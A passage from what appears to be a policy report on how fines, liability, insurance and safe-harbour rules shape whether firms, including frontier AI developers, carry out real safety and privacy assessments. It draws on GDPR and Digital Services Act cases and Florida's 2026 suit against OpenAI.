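Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported one fine over generative AI and none still in force. That count omits a €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika. In July 2026 the Garante also fined the operator of Character.AI, another chatbot service. European authorities have therefore fined AI companies, but so far only small sums.

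### Clearview AI, beyond the reach of collectors

Clearview AI is an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition service for the police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority also ordered it to stop using French residents' photographs and threatened it with the same penalty as Google, €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview did not respond, and in 2023 the French authority demanded another €5.2 million for 52 days. The Netherlands added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million.

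Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it and does not appear to have paid any of its GDPR fines. It has no EU presence, which DLA Piper says makes sanctions hard to enforce. European authorities have no office to search or local bank account to seize, and American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments.

Campaigners and regulators have turned to Clearview's managers instead. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether the company's directors were personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Personal liability could matter to a manager who wants to travel to Europe, even if the company has nothing to lose there.

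Even in the United States, where courts could enforce a judgment against it, Clearview could not afford a large payment. In a settlement that an American judge approved in 2025, people who had sued over their photographs received a 23% stake in the company instead.

Most frontier AI developers have offices and paying customers in Europe, so an authority could collect fines from them much as it could from Google. A developer that only released a model for public download, with no sales or staff in Europe, would be harder to collect from, as Clearview has been, and raising the percentage of revenue it could be fined would have little effect.

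### Did firms change what they do?

Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, found that companies' shares fell about 1% more than expected in the three days after a fine. For a large company, that loss in market value can far exceed the fine. The drop suggests that investors care about fines, and managers who own shares probably do too. But investors may have been reacting to likely lawsuits or lost business, and share prices can't be used to tell whether a company later handled data differently.

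Observing what firms did with data gives better evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies each used, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, before any authority had fined anyone under it, the number fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising companies, the group regulators were scrutinising most.

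This resembles the behavior of the paper mills, which responded to their opinion of the regulator. Websites seem to have prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come, except where they were being monitored. Another possible explanation is that websites removed services in a panic and restored those that turned out to be lawful.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that European firms also reduced their data storage by 26% relative to similar American firms. Storage costs money, so this was a change in the firms' operations and not just their paperwork. But the study measured the effect of the whole law, and firms might have responded to its rules and publicity even if the maximum fine had been much smaller.

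Few studies follow the same firms before and after a fine, or follow the rivals of a fined firm, as Shimshack and Ward did with mills. The French data protection authority did something similar when it counted cookies on popular websites. The share of sites placing more than six third-party cookies fell from 24% to 12% between 2021 and 2024, while the authority was issuing orders and fines over cookies. But browsers were also restricting these cookies at the time, and the authority had no comparison group.

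In a survey that noyb published in 2024, about six in ten privacy professionals said that a fine on another organisation would influence their own, and 74% said that an authority visiting an average company would find significant violations. The two answers are compatible, because respondents can believe that fines work and also that their employers do not expect to be fined. Noyb campaigns for stronger enforcement, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

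### Influence or paperwork

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries before the GDPR existed. In the United States and Germany, they found officers who advised senior managers and helped design products. In France and Spain, more officers spent their time on registrations and other formalities. Bamberger and Mulligan thought that officers gained influence where the law set broad goals and an active regulator could punish a firm unpredictably, because managers then needed someone to judge what the regulator and the public would accept. Where the rules were detailed, managers had a list of requirements, and the officer's job was to complete it.

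*Industry Unbound* (Waldman, 2021) gave a much less flattering account of technology companies. Engineers described designing products with little input from privacy staff. Companies pointed to policies, training sessions and completed assessments as proof that they took privacy seriously, and a growing industry sold software to produce those records. Waldman drew on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had studied workplace discrimination law and found that courts came to accept such internal procedures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked.

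Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman partly because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, so they probably saw some of the best departments. Waldman also talked to engineers, who could say whether the privacy office's work reached the product. Both accounts can be true of the same company, since a privacy officer might have a large budget and regular meetings with the board while the product team fills in a form the week before launch.

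Heavier fines would give the officer a bigger budget in either case. A legislator who wants to know whether fines are working should therefore ask how often privacy staff have delayed or stopped a product. That can't be inferred from the number of privacy officers. Neither book measured how this frequency varies with the size of a fine.

### What impact assessments reveal

Impact assessments are the closest parallel to AI safety assessments, but firms do not have to publish them. Outsiders mostly see the ones that went wrong or that a public body chose to release.

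The GDPR gives firms a reason to understate risk in their assessments. If a firm concludes that a high risk will remain despite its precautions, it must consult the authority before going ahead. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can take six more. A firm that describes the remaining risk as moderate can launch at once. In the earlier model, consultation can add as much as 14 weeks of delay to R, the cost of real assessment, but only for firms that find a high remaining risk.

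A thorough assessment can lead a company to change its product without a fine, as the Dutch government showed in 2018. It hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine the version of Microsoft Office that its civil servants used. The consultancy found that the software was sending Microsoft large amounts of information about how people used it, and identified several high risks. The government published the report and negotiated with Microsoft, which changed its software and contract terms. The government was a customer with some 300,000 workstations, and it had no stake in a result favourable to Microsoft.

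Authorities can also judge an assessment's substance, although they usually see it only after the product is in use. In 2023 Britain's regulator, which applies a near-copy of the GDPR, issued a preliminary notice against Snap, saying it might not have properly assessed the risks its AI chatbot posed to children. The threat of an order led Snap to carry out a more thorough review, and the regulator closed the case without a penalty in 2024. Millions of people had been using the chatbot in the meantime.

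In 2025, Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million over facial recognition at boarding gates. Aena had carried out impact assessments, but the authority judged them inadequate. The law firm CMS cites the case as a warning about insufficient assessments. Although the fine was under 0.2% of Aena's turnover and Aena said it would appeal, the case shows that an authority can detect an inadequate assessment, not just a missing one.

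Lateness is much easier to prove. The Garante's case against Character.AI's operator included a late impact assessment, poor information for users and weak protection for children. The total fine was €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. A fine that small is unlikely to make a company with a popular chatbot delay a launch.

These cases prove that some firms do assessments badly and that some assessments lead to real changes, but not how common either is, because authorities and journalists don't choose cases at random. An authority could get a much better answer by demanding a random sample of assessments from firms and having experts grade them.

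### Yearly audits with a 6% ceiling

The EU combined large fines with compulsory audits in the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Each year, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they defy an order.

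For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. It must later publish the audit report, its risk assessment and its response, though it can remove confidential material. The GDPR has no comparable requirement, and a firm can keep its impact assessment private unless an authority demands it. The Commission also supervises the largest platforms itself, so a case does not depend on which country a company is based in.

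The auditor still depends heavily on the platform. The Commission's detailed rules require each platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor can reasonably use these for a duty such as answering complaints on time. They are less useful for judging whether a platform has looked hard enough for risks to children, because a platform that hasn't is unlikely to have set itself a demanding benchmark.

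On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging the social network X €120 million for three breaches. X gave its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, which misled users about which accounts were genuine. Its public archive of advertisements lacked important information, and X obstructed researchers seeking access to public data.

Any determined user could have observed and documented all three breaches, and none concerned the quality of X's risk assessment. The audits did not uncover them. The Commission opened its case in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, several months before the platforms released their first audit reports. It took two years to punish the breaches.

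How severe the fine was depends on whose turnover counts. Outside estimates put X's 2024 revenue at roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so a 6% ceiling based on X alone would have been around €130 million to €155 million, and the €120 million fine would have been most of that. If the Commission had also counted Elon Musk's other companies, such as SpaceX, the fine would have been a small part of the ceiling. Legislators should settle this in the statute, because many AI developers belong to larger groups or share an owner with other businesses.

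The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. An authority that expects political pressure or a court challenge may impose smaller fines or start fewer cases, and a higher maximum fine would not protect it from either.

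The Commission at first continued to enforce the Act against X. In January 2026 it opened a new investigation after people used Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features, as the Act requires. Because it concerns the substance of an AI risk assessment, this case is a closer parallel to the frontier AI laws than the breaches behind the €120 million fine.

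## Liability: making firms pay for harm

A fine based on turnover can be much smaller than the damage a firm does. Liability ties the payment to the damage, and it needs no inspector because victims can sue. But it doesn't require a firm to assess anything. A firm that faces only liability will test its AI system if it expects the results to reduce what it may later have to pay.

### What a court rewards

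Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares the two rules using a simple model. A firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that does harm h. The total expected cost to society is:

x + p(x)h

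In theory, strict liability and negligence lead a firm to take the same level of care. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both its precautions and the accidents it causes, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. Under negligence, a court can set that same level as the legal standard, and the firm will meet it to avoid paying for accidents.

A court applying negligence has to work out the right level of care and observe what the firm did, while under strict liability it has to observe only the harm. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court cannot observe. Negligence gives the driver no reason to check it more often, but strict liability does, because fewer accidents mean fewer payments. The depth of an AI safety assessment is also hard for a court to observe.

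Suppose the invented developer has a model with a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, for an expected harm of $10 million, and could afford to pay the full $500 million. As before, a real assessment costs $4 million and cosmetic work costs $0.2 million. The assessment halves the risk, while the cosmetic work has no effect on it. A court always accepts the real assessment as reasonable care, but accepts the cosmetic work only some of the time. The table shows the developer's expected costs.

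| What the developer does | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $10m |
| Cosmetic work that the court accepts half the time | $5.2m | $10.2m |
| Cosmetic work that the court accepts 80% of the time | $2.2m | $10.2m |
| Real assessment | $4m | $9m |

Cosmetic compliance work is a firm's cheapest choice under a negligence rule if it convinces the court more than 62% of the time that the firm took reasonable care. It wastes money under strict liability, because paperwork doesn't reduce the damages the firm owes.

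Courts have some advantages over regulators in spotting assessments done only for show. After an accident, the victims' lawyers can demand internal emails and question the testers under oath. But in hindsight, a reasonable assessment can look careless because it missed the fault that caused the accident. If courts often make that mistake, negligence liability gives firms less reason to do assessments properly.

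Strict liability also discourages firms from deploying a risky system too widely. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how many customers to serve. American courts nevertheless use negligence for most accidents and reserve strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

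### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

Both rules weaken when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person treats the risk as a risk of losing $30,000.

A firm worth $10 billion that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm is in the same position. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so it expects to pay at most $100 million.

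Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of this accident, reducing the expected harm by $500 million. It would save the firm $50 million under strict liability but the whole $100 million under negligence, because a firm that takes the required care owes nothing. If the precaution costs $80 million, the firm would therefore take it under negligence but not under strict liability. If it costs $200 million, the firm would skip it under either rule, although society would gain a net $300 million from it.

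For this reason, Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. Richard MacMinn's reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite when care costs money and not just effort. A firm bankrupted by an accident would have lost the money it spent on safety to its victims anyway, so strict liability makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. With a 1% chance of an accident, the discount is at most 1% of the precaution's cost, which is too small to change the example.

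Some frontier developers are worth much more than $10 billion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI put the company's value at more than $850 billion. But market value is not cash, and if a developer's model caused a catastrophe, investors would probably sell its shares just as victims started to sue.

### Proving cause and waiting for payment

Even a firm that can pay may never have to, because victims must prove that its product caused their harm. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims must show that the chatbot made a difference, even though the criminal may also have used search engines, books and other companies' models. OpenAI faces three private suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the alleged gunman had consulted ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*,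 the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. It argues that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one.

Delay reduces the incentive further, as it does with fines. If the victims in the $100 billion example had a 30% chance of proving their case, the firm's expected payment would fall from $100 million to $30 million. If the firm paid ten years later, discounting at 8% a year would reduce that to about $14 million in today's money, or 1.4% of the expected harm.

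Asbestos shows that when harm takes decades to appear, the firm responsible may be unable to pay for all of it. Many workers developed cancer long after inhaling the fibres, and the manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its liabilities later paid most claimants a tenth or less of the value assigned to their claims.

The prospect of a lawsuit gives a firm the least incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Money cannot compensate people who have died, and after a sufficiently bad disaster there might be no working court where their families could sue.

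### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or direct regulation is better: whether firms or the regulator know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Some features of frontier AI favour liability, and others favour regulation. Developers know their own models much better than any government office does, which favours liability. Liability may also cost less to run, since courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check firms that never hurt anyone. But a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims might be unable to trace the harm to the developer. Both problems favour regulation. Shavell thought that authorities should directly regulate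 activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

A legislature can also combine regulation with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a companion paper by Shavell, found that this was generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators have incomplete information, and liability deters firms less when they might not be sued or could not pay. An AI law could require a minimum assessment and rely on liability to encourage firms to look for risks that the regulator had not thought of.

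### How firms respond to liability

Pollution again provides the best evidence, and it suggests that firms sometimes reorganize to avoid paying. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to carcinogens. They found that small companies had multiplied in the more hazardous industries, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

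Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used records of toxic spills and differences in when American states adopted strict liability for hazardous waste to study the rule's effects. Strict liability did not reduce spills uniformly. It changed the relationship between spills and firm size, which suggested that large companies were leaving riskier processes to small firms with little to lose. Neither study observed a company deciding to do this; both inferred it from the number of small firms or the pattern of spills.

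A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling provided a cleaner test. It limited parent companies' liability for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution, and it changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries invested less in pollution control, and higher production did not seem to explain the increase. This is good evidence that liability affects spending on prevention, though a factory's emissions are much easier to trace than harm from an AI model.

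An AI company could use the same tactic and train its riskiest model in a subsidiary that owns very little. Lawmakers can prevent this by making the parent company liable too, much as the GDPR counts the whole group's turnover when setting maximum fines.

### Damages without proof of harm

A law can get around the problem of proof by giving victims a fixed sum for the violation itself. Illinois did this in 2008 with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans. A company must have a written policy on keeping and deleting the data, tell people it is collecting their data, and get their written consent. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, plus legal fees.

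Few people sued before 2015. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint at a Six Flags amusement park, that people could sue over a violation without showing any further harm. Lawyers then filed well over a thousand class actions within about five years, many over clocks that scanned employees' fingerprints. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over using facial recognition to suggest names for people in photographs. A jury found that the railway company BNSF had broken the law 45,600 times, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. A judge set the damages aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

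Some companies changed their products. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people, although it was also under pressure from regulators and campaigners. In Illinois, Google turned off a feature that matched selfies to paintings, and Sony did not sell its robot dog. In 2022 Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. Class actions under this law, along with similar claims, also led to the settlement that gave victims a stake in Clearview.

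Many employers could comply more simply by publishing a policy and having workers sign a consent form. This made a real difference because workers learned what the clock was recording. But employers still had little reason to check whether the system was secure. The Act also required them to protect the data, yet the lawsuits concentrated on missing consent, which was much easier to prove than poor security.

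The size of the damages depended heavily on how courts counted violations. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that each time an employee of the hamburger chain White Castle scanned a finger, the company could be committing a separate violation of the law. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 people. The court said judges could award less and asked the legislature to clarify its intent.

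In August 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. The legislature kept the private right of action and the damages of $1,000 for negligence and $5,000 for recklessness, so a firm with many employees or customers can still owe a substantial amount. For 9,500 people, the total would be $9.5 million for negligence or $47.5 million for recklessness. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million.

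If an AI law offered $1,000 to every job applicant whose employer had skipped an audit, employers would probably buy audits quickly. But the same damages would do little to improve those audits, because it is much easier for an applicant to show that a report is missing than to show that it is worthless.

### Gabriel Weil's case for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make liability cover catastrophes that no firm could pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The size of the award would reflect the uninsurable risk that the developer took, and victims would not have to prove malice or recklessness. Weil would also treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous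 activities, so that strict liability applied.

In the earlier example, the firm can pay for $10 billion of a $100 billion disaster. At a 1% chance per year, the other $90 billion is $900 million of expected harm each year that the firm can ignore. Suppose the same weakness in its model also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident. Punitive damages of $9 billion for that accident would make the firm expect to pay the missing $900 million. It would then have a reason to assess its models for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe.

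The proposal depends on small accidents being fairly common. The firm has only $10 billion to pay punitive damages, so the chance of a small accident must be at least 9% a year for the calculation to work. A weakness that causes no small accident before a disaster would lead to no punitive damages.

American law is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A legislature could change that by statute, but the US Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution limits these awards. In 2003 it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. If the small accident did $50 million of damage, an award of $9 billion would be 180 times as much. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The proposal depends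 on courts treating a risk to the whole public differently, which they might do.

Juries would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If one expert put the annual chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.01%, the correct award in the example would be $9 billion under the first estimate and $90 million under the second. Firms might respond by settling small cases quickly and confidentially, before a jury could hear about the larger risk.

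### When insurers would make developers more careful

A law can also require firms to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. Few firms would buy enough insurance voluntarily. The fair premium for the $100 billion risk is $1 billion a year, and $900 million of that would cover losses that the firm would not bear if it were uninsured.

With compulsory full insurance, the precaution that halves the risk would reduce the fair premium by $500 million, so the firm would spend $200 million on it. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has taken the precaution, the premium stays the same and the firm saves nothing by being careful. Shavell warned in 1986 that insurance could make risks worse in this situation, for example if an insurer could not tell how well a nuclear plant trained its operators.

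Two studies of the fuel industry show the effects of requiring firms to carry insurance or post bonds. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, examined 14 years of leaks from underground fuel tanks. When Michigan closed a public fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks, tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Leaks fell by more than 20%, because insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks and owners closed or replaced them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about 6% of Texas oil and gas producers left the market when the state required them to post bonds. Most of those that left were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than the firms that stayed.

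An insurer can easily check the age and design of a tank, but it would find the quality of an AI safety assessment much harder to judge. It also has no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) analysed whether insurers could make frontier AI developers more careful. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, because a firm has less reason to avoid losses that somebody else will cover. An insurer can counter this by leaving part of the loss with the firm, monitoring its work, charging riskier firms more, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm overall if these measures prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

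Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers. A company that harms its own customers may lose business even without a lawsuit, so insurers add less there. Developers racing for market share may also neglect rare disasters, and some founders may be overconfident. But insurers have often disappointed in other industries. Some underpriced risks to win business, and some encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer that accepted a checklist as proof of safety would give firms another reason to comply only on paper.

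Trout would therefore require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. They would all use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the firms it covers. With no competitor to undercut it, the insurer could afford its own safety researchers. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, because a disaster at one would cost them all. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure.

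The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and examples from other industries because no such insurer exists for frontier AI. A mutual might also be lenient with its members if they all wanted lower premiums and fewer inspections. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

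Even a good insurer could cover only part of a very large loss. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, less than a sixth of the $100 billion in the example. Shavell (2005) also considered requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, which gives them more to lose and does not depend on an insurer being able to judge how careful they are. A high minimum would exclude small developers, including some whose work would do more good than harm.

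### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Uthmeier called it the first such suit by a state and accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability for defective design, failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation.

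Several of the allegations concern safety assessment. The complaint alleges that in 2024 OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, tested the model for one week when it needed months, and told the public that its testing was adequate. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If the state proves this, the case could make a rushed assessment expensive even though no AI law at the time specified how long OpenAI had to test.

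The state is seeking damages, including punitive damages, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. The total penalty again depends on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If the court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, about five months of ChatGPT's revenue at the $2 billion a month reported in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026). If it counted each misleading advertisement once, the maximum might be well under $1 million.

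OpenAI replied in June that it had built protections for minors into its products, including an age-prediction tool and parental controls. In September a spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Neither statement, as reported, addressed the allegation about the one-week test.

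Much of the case has been about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, WQCS reported in July (*OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). By 10 September, a federal judge had sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

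According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), Florida asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists this motion as the latest step and the case as still under deliberation. When Florida filed the motion, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Walker and Lotz did not attribute the pause to the suit, and the company was also dealing with a series of security incidents.

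Florida's misrepresentation claims rest on its consumer protection law, which lets the state seek civil penalties for a deceptive statement without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. To win the damages it seeks for negligence and strict liability, the state still has to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the harm.

A developer could protect itself from misrepresentation claims by testing more thoroughly, but saying less about safety would protect it at lower cost. A disclosure mandate like those in the state frontier laws also penalizes a developer for failing to disclose, though only public authorities can seek the penalty.

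## Rewarding firms that find and report their own problems

A firm can also avoid making false statements about a danger by never finding out about it. If investigators can use a firm's own test results against it, every test carries a legal risk, and a larger penalty increases that risk. Avoiding tests for this reason is deliberate ignorance. Lawmakers can weaken this motive with a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes a penalty for firms that meet stated conditions, such as prompt self-reporting.

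### When a bigger fine discourages looking

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that liability can discourage companies from policing their own staff. Policing deters some offences, which lowers a company's expected fines, but it also exposes others, which raises them.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives the example of a company deciding whether to monitor its employees. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring prevents two offences, but the company loses money by it whatever the size of the fine. Its expected fines rise by $0.5 million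 if each fine is $1 million, and by $5 million if each is $10 million.

With other numbers, a higher fine can encourage monitoring. If monitoring cut the offences to two and raised the probability of detection only to one in three, the company would expect to pay two-thirds of a fine, and it would spend $2 million on monitoring if the fine exceeded $6 million. Higher fines encourage monitoring only if monitoring reduces offences by a larger factor than it raises the probability of detection.

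Authorities often learn what a company has discovered about itself, because they can subpoena its records and its employees can talk. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, where American investigators used the firm's trading records and taped telephone calls. Their model concerns deliberate offences by employees, but a developer that tests an AI model has a similar problem. If it finds ten dangerous faults and can fix only six, an investigator can use its report to find the other four.

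Arlen and Kraakman would set a high default penalty and reduce it for firms that monitor their staff, investigate offences and report them. A firm that did all of this would still pay for the harm, which would give it a reason to prevent offences as well as report them. Courts would have to recognise adequate monitoring, which is difficult when the right method varies from firm to firm.

### The price of silence

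Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how an authority can get offenders to confess. A firm that knows about a breach will report it if the reduced fine, r, is no more than the expected fine for silence. That is the full fine, F, multiplied by the chance of discovery, d:

r ≤ dF

If the fine is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, a firm that stays silent expects to pay $2 million, so it does better to report if the reduced fine is below that. The authority saves the cost of detecting the firm, and the firm exchanges an uncertain large fine for a certain small one. A discount of 80% hardly weakens deterrence, because a firm deciding whether to break the law expects to pay about $2 million whether or not it later reports.

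A bigger discount for self-reporting weakens deterrence. If a breach earns a firm $1.5 million, an expected fine of $2 million makes it unprofitable, but a full waiver lets the firm confess and keep the $1.5 million. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that discounts for self-reporting or for compliance programmes can increase harm where deterrence is already weak, because they make misconduct more profitable.

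The formula also assumes that the firm already knows about the breach. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that the reduced fine must be strictly below the expected fine if searching costs money. Let c be the cost of a search and b the chance that there is a breach for it to find. A firm that does not search expects to pay bdF, while one that searches and reports expects to pay c + br. Searching is cheaper if:

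r < dF − c/b

If a search costs $0.6 million and the chance of a breach is 50%, the reduced fine has to be below $0.8 million for the search to be worthwhile. The hypothetical AI developer's real assessment costs $4 million. At the same 50% chance, even a full waiver would make the assessment worthwhile only if the expected fine for a breach the developer had not found itself exceeded $8 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to be above $40 million. A safe harbour therefore cannot make up for a weak penalty, although the assessment might have other benefits for the developer.

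Reduced fines for self-reporting also can't make up for weak enforcement. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) describes the EPA's retreat from guarding clean air and water. If such a retreat cut the chance of discovery from 20% to 5%, the expected fine for staying silent would fall to $0.5 million, and a firm offered a reduced fine of $1.9 million would not report.

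### When a report also brings lawsuits

Firms often fear lawsuits as well as fines. New York's employers had reason to hide poor bias audits because publishing them could help rejected applicants sue. If disclosure in the $10 million example also leads to $5 million in damages, a firm that stays silent faces an expected cost of 0.2 × $15 million, or $3 million. A firm that reports pays at least $5 million, so even waiving the entire fine would not give it a financial reason to report.

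The table shows what happens if the authority waives the whole fine for a firm that reports its own problems and the law changes in one other way.

| Rule | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m fine, 20% chance of discovery, no damages | $2m | Nothing | Report |
| The same, with $5m of damages | $3m | $5m | Stay silent |
| Fine raised to $25m | $6m | $5m | Report |
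| Chance of discovery raised to 40% | $6m | $5m | Report |
| Damages halved for firms that report | $3m | $2.5m | Report |

A firm will report its own problem only if the fine exceeds $20 million, the chance of discovery exceeds one in three, or the law cuts damages by more than 40% for firms that report. The agency that imposes the fine usually has no say over damages, so the legislature has to set the fine and the cut in damages together.

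Cutting damages takes money from people the firm has hurt, unless the cut applies only to the punitive part. American competition law limits the cut in this way. Victims of a price-fixing cartel can normally claim three times their loss, but since 2004 a company that reports the cartel and cooperates with the victims has had to pay only their actual loss. If $3 million of the $5 million in the example were punitive damages, the same approach would reduce the cost of reporting to $2 million without reducing the victims' compensation.

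Legislatures can also reduce the cost of reporting by keeping reports confidential, as California and Illinois do with incident reports. If only 40% of confidential reports led to a successful claim, reporting would cost a firm $2 million on average. But the victims in the other 60% of cases would get nothing and might never learn what had happened. I expect most legislatures would find it easier to raise the fine for not reporting.

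### The EPA's nine conditions

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. The agency's civil penalties generally have two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the company gained from it. If a company meets the policy's nine conditions, the EPA waives the gravity part and does not recommend criminal prosecution, but it can still recover the gain.

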